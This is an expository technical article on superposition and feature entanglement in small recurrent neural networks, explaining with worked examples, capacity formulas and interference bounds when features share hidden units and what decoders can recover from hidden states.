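# Superposition and feature entanglement in small recurrent networks, and what can be read from their hidden states

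## Recurrent networks, hidden states and features

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. The network has no other access to earlier inputs, so they can affect later outputs only through the hidden state. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described the simple form that later designs build on. Neuroscientists use recurrent networks as models of brain circuits, and engineers have returned to them because they handle long sequences efficiently.

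You can look in the hidden state to find out what a trained network has picked up from its inputs. This is difficult because a single number in the hidden state often responds to several unrelated things, which can happen for more than one reason.

### One input through two steps

A simple recurrent network updates its hidden state $h$ and computes its output $y$ at each step $t$ by

$$h_t = \phi(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t .$$

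The matrix $W_x$ maps the current input $x_t$ into the state, $W_h$ carries the old state forward and mixes its entries, and $W_y$ computes the output from the new state. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately; a common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The same matrices apply at every step, and the state usually starts at zero. Each entry of the hidden state is a *unit* (or neuron), and the number of units is the network's *width*.

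Take a network with one input and two units, a ReLU and no offset. Let $W_x$ be the column $(1, 0)$ and let $W_h$ have rows $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. An input of 1 arrives at the first step, so $h_1 = (1, 0)$. At the second step $W_h$ turns that state into $(0.5, 0.5)$, a second input of 1 adds $(1, 0)$, and $h_2 = (1.5, 0.5)$. For any non-negative inputs the state after two steps is

$$h_2 = x_1\,(0.5,\ 0.5) + x_2\,(1,\ 0).$$

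The first unit now holds a mixture of both inputs, but both can still be recovered. Twice the second unit gives $x_1$, and the first unit minus the second gives $x_2$.

The same input lies along $(1, 0)$ when it is new and along $(0.5, 0.5)$ one step later. In general, when a network's recurrence has no activation function, an input that is $s$ steps old lies along $W_h^s W_x$ (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*). Old and new inputs must therefore share the same few dimensions.

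Many practical networks add gates. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a number between 0 and 1 for each element of the hidden state, which sets how much of the old value to replace. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector alongside the hidden state. Gates change how long the network keeps a value, but the problem of reading the state is the same as in a network without them.

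### Weights are not width

A network with 100 units, 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 10,000 weights in $W_h$, 1,000 in $W_x$ and 1,000 in $W_y$, or 12,000 in total without the offsets. Its hidden state has only 100 numbers, so it can hold at most 100 mutually orthogonal directions (directions at right angles to one another). Doubling the width raises the number of weights to 44,000 but the number of orthogonal directions only to 200, so a network can have more weights than it needs and still have very few orthogonal directions in its state.

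Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the two resources separately. For the weights, they trained networks to attach random yes-or-no labels to random inputs and tuned the number of examples until the stored information peaked. Every common design held between 3 and 6 bits per weight, about 5 on average. For the units, they asked networks to reproduce a random vector of 64 numbers some steps after seeing it. Networks with fewer than 64 units made errors and wider ones reproduced it almost perfectly, which comes to about one real number per unit. (A vector whose entries are mostly zero is an easier case, and that is where the possibility of packing more features than dimensions comes from.)

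Performance at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text followed the number of weights, not the number of units. Collins and colleagues concluded that memory for inputs is not a practical bottleneck. This is some evidence that networks of ordinary width are not severely short of space in their hidden states, but it is based on task error, which does not show how the contents of the state are arranged.

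"Small" here means a width of 2 to about 1,000 units. Elman used 2 hidden units for one task and 20 for another. By the count above, these networks have 8 and 640 weights, respectively.

A heavily parameterised, or overparameterised, network has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training examples. Suppose the 12,000-weight network trains on 500 sequences, each with one yes-or-no label. At 5 bits per weight, it could store around 60,000 random labels, 120 times as many as it needs. Collins and colleagues reached 5 bits per weight with hundreds to thousands of tuning runs per network, so ordinary training would achieve less, but the difference hardly matters with so much excess capacity.

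"Little data" means so few independent sequences that the network could fit them by memorising each one. A small network can still be trained on a lot of data. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs as narrow as 48 units (roughly 14,000 weights in the recurrent cell) on a million sequences.

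### Features, concepts and decoders

One of Elman's tasks gives a clear example of features in a hidden state. A network with two hidden units had to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000, where every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through the stream, one hidden unit was highly active when recent inputs were identical and the other when they alternated, so each tracked a property of the recent past that no single input contains.

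A *feature* is a property of the input or its history that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A *concept* is a property that a person has named in advance and wants to read from the hidden state. A network may not represent a given concept, and it may have features that nobody has thought to look for.

"Feature" is harder to define than this suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, then anything a network has found that people have not is excluded. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. This definition is also hard to apply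 to a network of 50 units, because it depends on what a much larger network would do.

A *feature direction* is the vector that a feature adds to the hidden state when it is present. In the two-step example, $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the direction for "the previous input" and $(1, 0)$ the direction for "the current input". A *decoder* is any procedure that estimates feature values from the hidden state, and the subtraction that recovered $x_2$ was a linear one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, score a decoder on feature $i$ by

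$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error on } f_i}{\text{variance of } f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's value. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. The score belongs to the decoder as much as to the network, so a poor one from a linear decoder does not prove that the feature is absent.

### The linear representation hypothesis

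Talk of feature directions assumes that features have directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* makes the assumption explicit: the hidden state is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

with one fixed direction $w_i$ for each of $d$ features. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to hidden state has to be linear.

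Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A unit that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, which produces a direction. A later unit can also pick out a linearly stored feature with a single multiplication by a weight matrix. Their argument concerned neural networks in general, but their experiments used feedforward networks, which keep no state from one input to the next.

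Support for the linear representation hypothesis in recurrent networks is mixed. When the recurrence has no activation function, the hypothesis holds for past inputs by algebra, as the rule $W_h^s W_x$ shows. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025), a thesis that preceded the paper by Sharma and colleagues, proves it for one kind of non-linear recurrence when inputs are extremely rare. In other cases, it has to be tested empirically. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features have linear directions, from a weak one, in which some do. Its table of evidence on particular features draws heavily on transformers, the feedforward design behind current language models, and the only recurrent network it includes is a counterexample.

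Csordás and colleagues found the counterexample in GRUs trained to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. They searched the final hidden state for a separate subspace, a group of directions, for each position in the sequence. They then swapped the contents of those subspaces between sequences and checked whether the network output the altered sequence. This worked every time at a width of 1,024 and 91% of the time at 512. It never worked at widths of 48 and 64, although those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

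The narrow networks stored each symbol at a scale that depended on its position, so that the symbols were nested like the layers of an onion. Edits based on this idea succeeded 83% and 87% of the time. The search that failed on these networks succeeded on equally narrow networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, which suggests that the failure was not just due to a weak search method.

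The strong hypothesis failed in the small networks, which is a problem for anyone trying to read them. The failure was limited, since the successful edits still consisted of adding one vector to another. But the narrow networks had no separate direction for each position, so a reading along any one direction mixes several layers.

Lee and colleagues add that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the location within it, the feature and the test data. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear decoders for "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while decoders for "mine or yours" reached 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems about right as a working assumption for recurrent networks, as long as one keeps its known failures in mind.

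### A rotation by 45 degrees

Suppose a hidden state has two units and stores two features, with the first feature along $(1, 0)$ and the second along $(0, 1)$. Each unit then holds one feature, and anybody can read the state by inspection. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The state becomes

$$h = \big(0.71\,(f_1 - f_2),\ \ 0.71\,(f_1 + f_2)\big).$$

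Both units now respond to both features, so they are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. The two feature directions are still at right angles, since their inner product is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. If $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, the units have values 0.71 and 2.12. Adding these values and multiplying by 0.71 recovers $f_1 = 2$, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 recovers $f_2 = 1$. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to make the point that whether a unit is polysemantic depends on the choice of coordinates, while the angles between feature directions do not.

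In a network without activation functions, the two versions are equivalent, because rotating the state and adjusting all three matrices to match produces exactly the same outputs. An activation function breaks this equivalence because it acts on each unit separately. If only the second feature is present, with value 1, the rotated state is $(-0.71, 0.71)$. A ReLU turns this into $(0, 0.71)$, and the decoder that worked before now outputs 0.5 for both features instead of 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a *privileged basis*. It makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

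*Superposition* is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover their values. It usually involves more features than dimensions, but definitions differ. Shi and colleagues require only overlap and recovery, so the two-step example at the start, whose directions are 45 degrees apart, qualifies. Elhage and colleagues' formal test excludes it because two independent directions in two dimensions leave no ambiguity. The wider definition suits recurrent networks better, since $W_h$ can bring directions closer together long before there are more features than dimensions.

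| Arrangement in two units | Polysemantic units | Overlapping directions | Exact linear recovery of all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one on each axis | None | No | Yes |
| The same two features, rotated by 45° | Both | No | Yes |
| Two inputs, one step apart | One | Yes | Yes |
| Three independent features | At least one | Yes | No |

Overlap causes *interference*, which is error in the reading of one feature due to other features. In the two-step example, reading the current input along its own direction $(1, 0)$ gives $x_2 + 0.5\,x_1$, where the second term is interference. The subtraction removes this term, but it requires knowing both directions. With three independent features in two dimensions, no subtraction can remove the interference for every input. *Sparsity* helps in this case, because features that are each absent from most inputs seldom interfere with one another.

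*Entanglement* is the broader condition in which features cannot be read or changed separately, and superposition is one cause of it. The onion-like GRUs show another cause, since their positions differ in scale and have no separate directions. The rotated pair looks entangled only when units are examined one at a time. A polysemantic unit in a trained network could therefore have any of several explanations, and examining that unit alone is not enough to tell which is right.

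The question is when small recurrent networks represent features on separate units, when they make features share directions, and what a decoder can then recover. The 100-unit network could represent five features on five separate units, but nothing so far shows that training would produce this arrangement. Most of the theory on this comes from feedforward toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, which have no recurrent weights $W_h$ and carry no information from earlier time steps.

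## How a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions

A layer can store more features than it has units if each feature is absent from most inputs and the decoder has an activation function. This result comes from feedforward networks, and applying it to recurrent hidden states is an inference. The exception is one counting argument about computation, which covers networks of any design.

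### Copying features through a narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues studied a network whose only task is to copy $d$ feature values through a layer with fewer than $d$ dimensions. The inputs are synthetic, with each value $f_i$ drawn independently to be zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Because the experimenters choose the features, they know exactly what the layer should contain, which nobody knows for a network trained on real data.

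The network squeezes these values into $m$ dimensions as a weighted sum $h$ of feature directions $w_i$, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. To read feature $i$ back, the network takes the inner product of $h$ with that feature's own direction, adds an offset and applies a ReLU:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Training adjusts the directions and offsets to minimise the average of

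$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

In one experiment, the layer had 5 dimensions for 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only the five most important features, at right angles to one another, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were dense (present in most inputs). As they became sparser, it stored more than five along overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to overlap, usually in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

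The ReLU makes the difference when only one feature is active, which is usual for non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. Any feature whose direction points away from the active one gets a negative score. The ReLU turns that score into zero, the correct value for an inactive feature, so the overlap causes no error. Without the ReLU, a negative score is as much of an error as a positive one, and Elhage and colleagues note that storing more features than dimensions then never helps.

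### Two features on one line

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. A layer with a single dimension holds two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The layer stores the first feature as $+1$ and the second as $-1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The estimate of the first feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, and the estimate of the second is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

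| Features $(f_1, f_2)$ | Probability | $h$ | Readback | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

When two features share a dimension, the readback fails only if both are present, so the expected error is $2p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that each feature is present. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as 0 gives an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 1/2. If the decoder guesses the average for the dropped feature instead of 0, the error from dropping it falls to $p(1-p)$, and sharing is better only when $p$ is below 1/3.

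The readback has to be non-linear for this to work. (A linear probe on the same code never scores above 1/2, however sparse the features are.)

The more two features differ in importance, the rarer they have to be before they share. Suppose the loss weights errors on the second feature $I$ times as heavily as errors on the first. Sharing then gives a loss of $p^2(1+I)$, dropping the second feature gives $pI$, and dropping the first gives $p$. Sharing gives the lowest loss when $p$ is smaller than both $I/(1+I)$ and $1/(1+I)$. With equal importance the limit is 1/2, as before. If one feature matters ten times as much as the other, the limit falls to 1/11.

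Trained networks follow a similar pattern. Elhage and colleagues varied one feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the other's, varied the sparsity of both, and trained ten networks for each combination. The boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, sharing the dimension and giving the extra feature the whole dimension were sharp. Shi and colleagues also report that Tom McGrath found another outcome in an exact calculation for the version without offsets. When both features are important and dense, the best solution can store them in the same direction with equal weight, so the readback cannot separate them.

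### Triangles and pentagons

With two dimensions, three features can point 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two directions is $-1/2$. If only the first feature is active, with positive value $t$, the three scores are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, so the recovery is exact for every such $t$.

If two features are active with value $t$, interference from the other reduces each one's score to $t/2$. If all three are active with value $t$, their directions cancel and $h = 0$. An empty input also gives $h = 0$, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. When each feature is independently present 5% of the time, all three are present in only one input in 8,000, so this collision adds little to the average training loss.

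When Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional layer on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with an inner product of −0.81. If one feature is active with value 1, the ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, but the output for each neighbouring feature is still 0.31 instead of 0. The trained networks reduced this error with slightly negative offsets and adjusted the lengths of the directions to compensate.

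The pentagon changed shape when one feature's frequency changed. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction as the feature became more frequent and towards it as the feature became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the layer no longer represented the rare feature. A narrow layer may therefore not represent a rare concept at all, in which case the concept can't be read from it.

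In a toy model with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed small groups, each at right angles to the rest. The groups included opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neatness of these shapes is partly a quirk of the toy model.

### Feature capacity

It helps to have a number for how much of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of feature $i$ as

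$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j = i$, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Every overlap with another feature lowers that capacity, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0.

For the pentagon with directions of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, using unrounded values. Each feature has a capacity of $1/2.5 = 2/5$, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

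| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |

The total can never exceed the width. To see why, let $M = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, an $m \times m$ matrix, and assume that the directions span all $m$ dimensions. The denominator of $C_i$ is then $w_i^\top M w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(w_i^\top w_i)^2 \le (w_i^\top M w_i)(w_i^\top M^{-1} w_i)$, and therefore

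$$\sum_i C_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i^\top M^{-1} w_i \;=\; \mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M) \;=\; m .$$

If the directions span fewer dimensions, the same argument within their span gives a smaller total.

Total capacity is therefore fixed, and Scherlis and colleagues treat training as a way of dividing it among features. A feature's marginal gain is how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity given to that feature. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal gain. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal gain is still above this common level at a capacity of 1, and it gets no capacity if its gain is below that level even at a capacity of 0. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because otherwise it is better to give one feature a whole dimension than to split it.

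They solved this exactly for a network with squared activations that had to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. They measured sparsity by the kurtosis $k$, the average fourth power of a feature's value when its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If $k$ is at most 3, the $m$ most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none. If $k$ is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the importance above which a feature gets a whole dimension.

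For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and uniformly distributed around zero when present, the kurtosis is $k = 1.8/p$, so sharing becomes possible once $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.05$ the kurtosis is 36, and features with as little as 1/17.5 of the importance $\lambda$ still get part of a dimension. These thresholds are specific to this model, but the networks of Elhage and colleagues show the same general pattern, in which important features get their own dimensions, less important ones share them, and the least important are not represented.

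The squared model puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group, where each can overlap with many others, while the ReLU model puts them into small groups. A suitable rotation of the small groups would leave each unit responding to only a few features, but no rotation does this for a large group. Two layers with the same capacities can therefore differ a lot in how easy their units are to interpret.

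### How much overlap is unavoidable

There is also a limit on how well anyone could arrange the directions, whatever training does. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than $m$,

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m} .$$

The proof uses the $d \times d$ table of all inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those $m$ are equal, so it is at least $d^2/m$. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries, so subtracting $d$ for the diagonal leaves at least $d^2/m - d$ for the off-diagonal entries, which is the bound. For five directions in a plane the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon attains.

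Shi and colleagues connect the bound to decoding error. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and equal variance, and a decoder without a ReLU reads each along its own direction. For the pentagon, the total error is 7.5 times the variance of one feature, which is worse than the error of 5 from guessing the mean for every feature. A linear decoder that can use other directions can reduce the error to $d - m = 3$. Recurrent networks can use other directions because the output matrix $W_y$ is separate from the matrices that write to the state, but an error of 3 is still high compared with 5. Reducing it much further requires sparse features and a non-linear decoder.

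The bound is also higher for narrow layers, even with the same number of features per dimension. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the smallest possible root-mean-square overlap between two directions is about 0.09. With 100 features in 10 dimensions, it is 0.30. Superposition therefore works best in wide layers, and a network of 10 or 20 units has less to gain from it.

### Features that occur together

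Interference, which the calculations so far treat as noise, can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always appear together with the same value, and one dimension stores both in the same direction with weight 0.71. The readback for the first feature is $0.5 f_1 + 0.5 f_2$, which equals $f_1$ exactly because interference from the second feature supplies the missing half. If one of them appears alone with value 1, however, both read 0.5.

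Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the ReLU copying network on data with real correlations. Each of the 1.6 million training inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months of the year formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. No two months were at right angles, but a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

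Some words were readable only in context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary text but close to zero when presented alone. For 81% of the texts containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reading. A decoder's output for a concept may therefore partly reflect what usually appears with that concept. The ReLU and a negative offset suppress many of the resulting false positives, but they work best on data with the same correlations as the training data.

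In earlier, smaller experiments, Elhage and colleagues found instead that networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and merged them into a single direction if there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues argue that the results differ because many features in real text vary together along relatively few dimensions, and the earlier synthetic data lacked that structure. In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the features' directions formed a circle when the layer had fewer than 6 dimensions and opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own.

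Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours clusters. Storing $d$ features along directions of about unit length requires a total squared length of about $d$. If the features vary together along only $m$ dimensions, a total of about $m$ is enough. Independent features allow no such reduction, and stronger weight decay causes the network to store fewer of them.

A circle of directions doesn't prove that correlations produced it. In another experiment by Prieto and colleagues, a network learned to output the relative positions of pairs of American cities. Its internal vectors contained a map of the country because the task required coordinates, even though no cities were correlated in the data.

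None of these networks was recurrent. Similar clusters would not be surprising in a recurrent hidden state, because neighbouring inputs in a sequence are often correlated and weight decay is common, but this is a guess.

### Storing is cheaper than computing

The copying network only has to reproduce its input. A recurrent network also has to compute new features at every step, such as whether the last two inputs matched, and this takes more width.

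*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the width a layer needs to store features with the width it needs to compute them. If only a few of $N$ yes-or-no features are active at a time, storing them takes a width of order $\log N$, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. Computing $N$ features takes a width of at least order $\sqrt{N \log N}$, so $n$ units can compute at most order $n^2/\log n$ features.

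A counting argument gives a lower bound on a layer's width. If an architecture can output its $N$ inputs in any order, depending on its weights, then the weights must contain enough bits to specify one of $N!$ orders. That takes at least $\log_2 N!$ bits, or about $N \log_2 N$ for large $N$. A layer with $n$ units has about $n^2$ weights, so if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, $n$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{N \log N}$. A similar argument applies to networks that compute many pairwise ANDs, each of which is 1 when two chosen inputs are both 1. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks with a width of order $\sqrt{N}\,\log N$ that perform these tasks without error, so the bound is nearly tight.

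The bit count doesn't depend on architecture, so it applies to recurrent networks too. Running a network for more steps adds no weights and so doesn't raise the limit. Small networks rarely reach this limit, though. The 100-unit network described earlier could hold about 60,000 bits in its weights, enough to specify an ordering of roughly 5,500 features. Interference is likely to constrain an overparameterised network long before the number of weights does.

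The bound applies to architectures that must be able to perform any task in a large family. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one particular function can be much smaller. Even when suitable weights provably exist, training may not find them. In an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that Shi and colleagues review, a layer of 50 units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With a squared-error loss, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest. It shared its units among all 100 only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily. Squared error was enough to produce sharing in the copying networks, so results about storage may not carry over to computation, even in feedforward networks.

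Trained networks sometimes learn to share units between features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of sparse features. Without sharing, this takes two ReLU units per feature, but the network learned to do it with fewer units than features.

### From language models to small networks

The best evidence that superposition matters outside toy models comes from large language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. These models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap heavily.

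The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, as expected from the geometry when features far outnumber dimensions. In a version of the copying network, the error also fell as $1/m$ across a wide range of feature frequencies when the network stored nearly all features. The language models' loss followed a similar pattern, with a constant plus a term proportional to $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$.

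This is decent evidence that the output matrices are in superposition, but weaker evidence that superposition explains the models' performance. Larger models also have more layers, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge contribute to the loss. Shi and colleagues add that a matching exponent is not enough to identify the mechanism.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) assumed superposition and fitted up to 34 million directions to a single layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. By contrast, a small recurrent network with 10 inputs and 100 units, trained on few examples, may have fewer features than units, depending on how much of the past it has to remember.

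The amount of data also differs. Liu and colleagues drew new random inputs at every training step, for a total of at least 40 million. A few hundred sequences are a poor guide to which features are rare and which occur together, and the network can memorise the sequences instead of learning these patterns.

An ordinary training run does not necessarily reach the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional layers so hard to train that they fitted each one several times and kept the best. For a network with five hidden units and a ReLU on each, they trained 1,000 copies per setting. The best copies dedicated units to single features when the features were dense, and increasingly combined features in the same unit as the features became sparser. This model is closer to a recurrent network, whose activation function also acts on each unit, but they warn that the hidden ReLU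 has no useful role in a copying task and that the network bypasses it where possible.

The biggest difference may be the objective. Dropping any feature increases a copying network's error, but a recurrent network that outputs one yes-or-no label per sequence can drop features that don't affect the label without increasing its error. Those features have no importance, so by the capacity argument they should get no dimensions, and the few features that do affect the label should each get their own. If the units of such a network still respond to several features at once, a shortage of dimensions is probably not the reason.

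## Why features share units even when there is room

A network with 100 units and five features has more than enough units to give each feature its own, yet each unit may still respond to several features. This can result from symmetry in the equations, chance at initialisation, noise or the path that training takes, and some tasks require it. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these competing explanations contributes in a trained model. Researchers mostly know only the condition that each one requires.

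### Rotating the hidden state

Take a recurrence without an activation function, $h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$, with output $y_t = W_y h_t$. Let $Q$ be any rotation, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and define a new state $h'_t = Q h_t$. Then

$$h'_t = (Q W_h Q^\top)\,h'_{t-1} + (Q W_x)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = (W_y Q^\top)\,h'_t .$$

A network with the three bracketed matrices gives the same output as the original on every sequence. Its weights have the same total squared size, so weight decay does not favour either version. If the initial weights are independent normal draws, both versions' starting points are equally likely, and with plain gradient descent, rotating the starting point simply rotates the trained network. Training therefore does not favour the version with one feature per unit.

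Features normally share units when their directions are random. In a network with 100 units, a random direction of length 1 has entries of about 0.1 in size, so each of the five features affects nearly every unit to a similar degree. All 100 units are polysemantic, even if the five directions are exactly at right angles. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, it makes no sense to call the coordinates "neurons" in this situation.

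The outputs of a linear network do not determine the angles between its feature directions either. We can replace $Q$ with any invertible matrix $A$, and $Q^\top$ with $A^{-1}$, and $A$ can stretch the state as well as turn it. In the earlier two-step example, the current input lay along $(1, 0)$ and the previous one along $(0.5, 0.5)$. Without the ReLU, an $A$ with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$ moves these directions to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and leaves every output unchanged. But stretching usually changes the size of the weights, so weight decay can make training favor one version over another.

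This symmetry argument is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for many networks in practice. Sharma notes that features sometimes line up with units even when nothing in the architecture favours this, most likely because optimisers such as Adam scale their steps separately along each coordinate.

### What a ReLU changes

An activation function removes most of this freedom. $\mathrm{ReLU}(Qh)$ equals $Q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for every state $h$ only if $Q$ reorders the units, and reordering does not affect how many features each unit responds to. The units of a ReLU network therefore form a privileged basis.

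A ReLU leaves positive values alone, however, so a network can avoid its effect by keeping its units above zero. Take two features with values between 0 and 1, rotate them by 45 degrees as before, and add 1 to each unit:

$$h = \big(1 + 0.71\,(f_1 - f_2),\ \ 1 + 0.71\,(f_1 + f_2)\big).$$

The first unit never falls below 0.29 and the second never below 1, so the ReLU changes nothing. Subtracting 1 from each unit and rotating back recovers both features exactly. A ReLU network whose units stay positive on all its inputs is a linear network with an offset, so small rotations of its state again don't increase its error.

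Sharma found something similar in recurrent networks with two units and a ReLU in the recurrence. The networks were trained to reproduce an input between 5 and 13 steps after it arrived, and 99.9% of inputs were zero. In many of the best networks, most of the directions for inputs of different ages crowded into the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, instead of lining up with the two axes. The ReLU leaves states in that quadrant unchanged, so the network can keep transforming them for several steps. It sets a state with two negative coordinates to zero at the next step, which gives the network a quick way to forget.

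The ReLU clearly shaped these arrangements, but it did not assign features to units. The networks were also short of space, since they had to track at least six input ages in two dimensions. They are good evidence that a ReLU is not enough to separate features, but we can infer little from them about what it does in a network with units to spare.

In work that Shi and colleagues review, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the inputs that most strongly activate individual units and random directions. They found coherent patterns about as often for the random directions as for the units. Finding two apparent meanings in one unit is therefore weak evidence about why the unit has them.

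### Collisions at initialisation

Features can also end up on the same unit by accident. Lecomte et al. (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this *incidental polysemanticity* and show that it can occur even when there are ample units for every feature. Random starting weights make one unit slightly more responsive to a feature than the other units, and training then amplifies the difference. If the same unit starts out most responsive to two unrelated features, it may end up representing both.

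Their network resembles the copying network of Elhage and colleagues without its offsets. It has at least as many units as features, and a penalty on the total absolute activity of the hidden units. Each training input contains exactly one active feature. Let $w_{ik}$ be the weight of feature $i$ on unit $k$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. As long as interference is small, training changes $w_{ik}$ at a rate proportional to

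$$(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\,w_{ik} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{ik}).$$

The first term is larger for larger weights, but the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. Weights with magnitude above $\lambda/(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and the rest shrink. As the direction's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and more of the weights fall below it and shrink to zero, until a single unit carries the feature.

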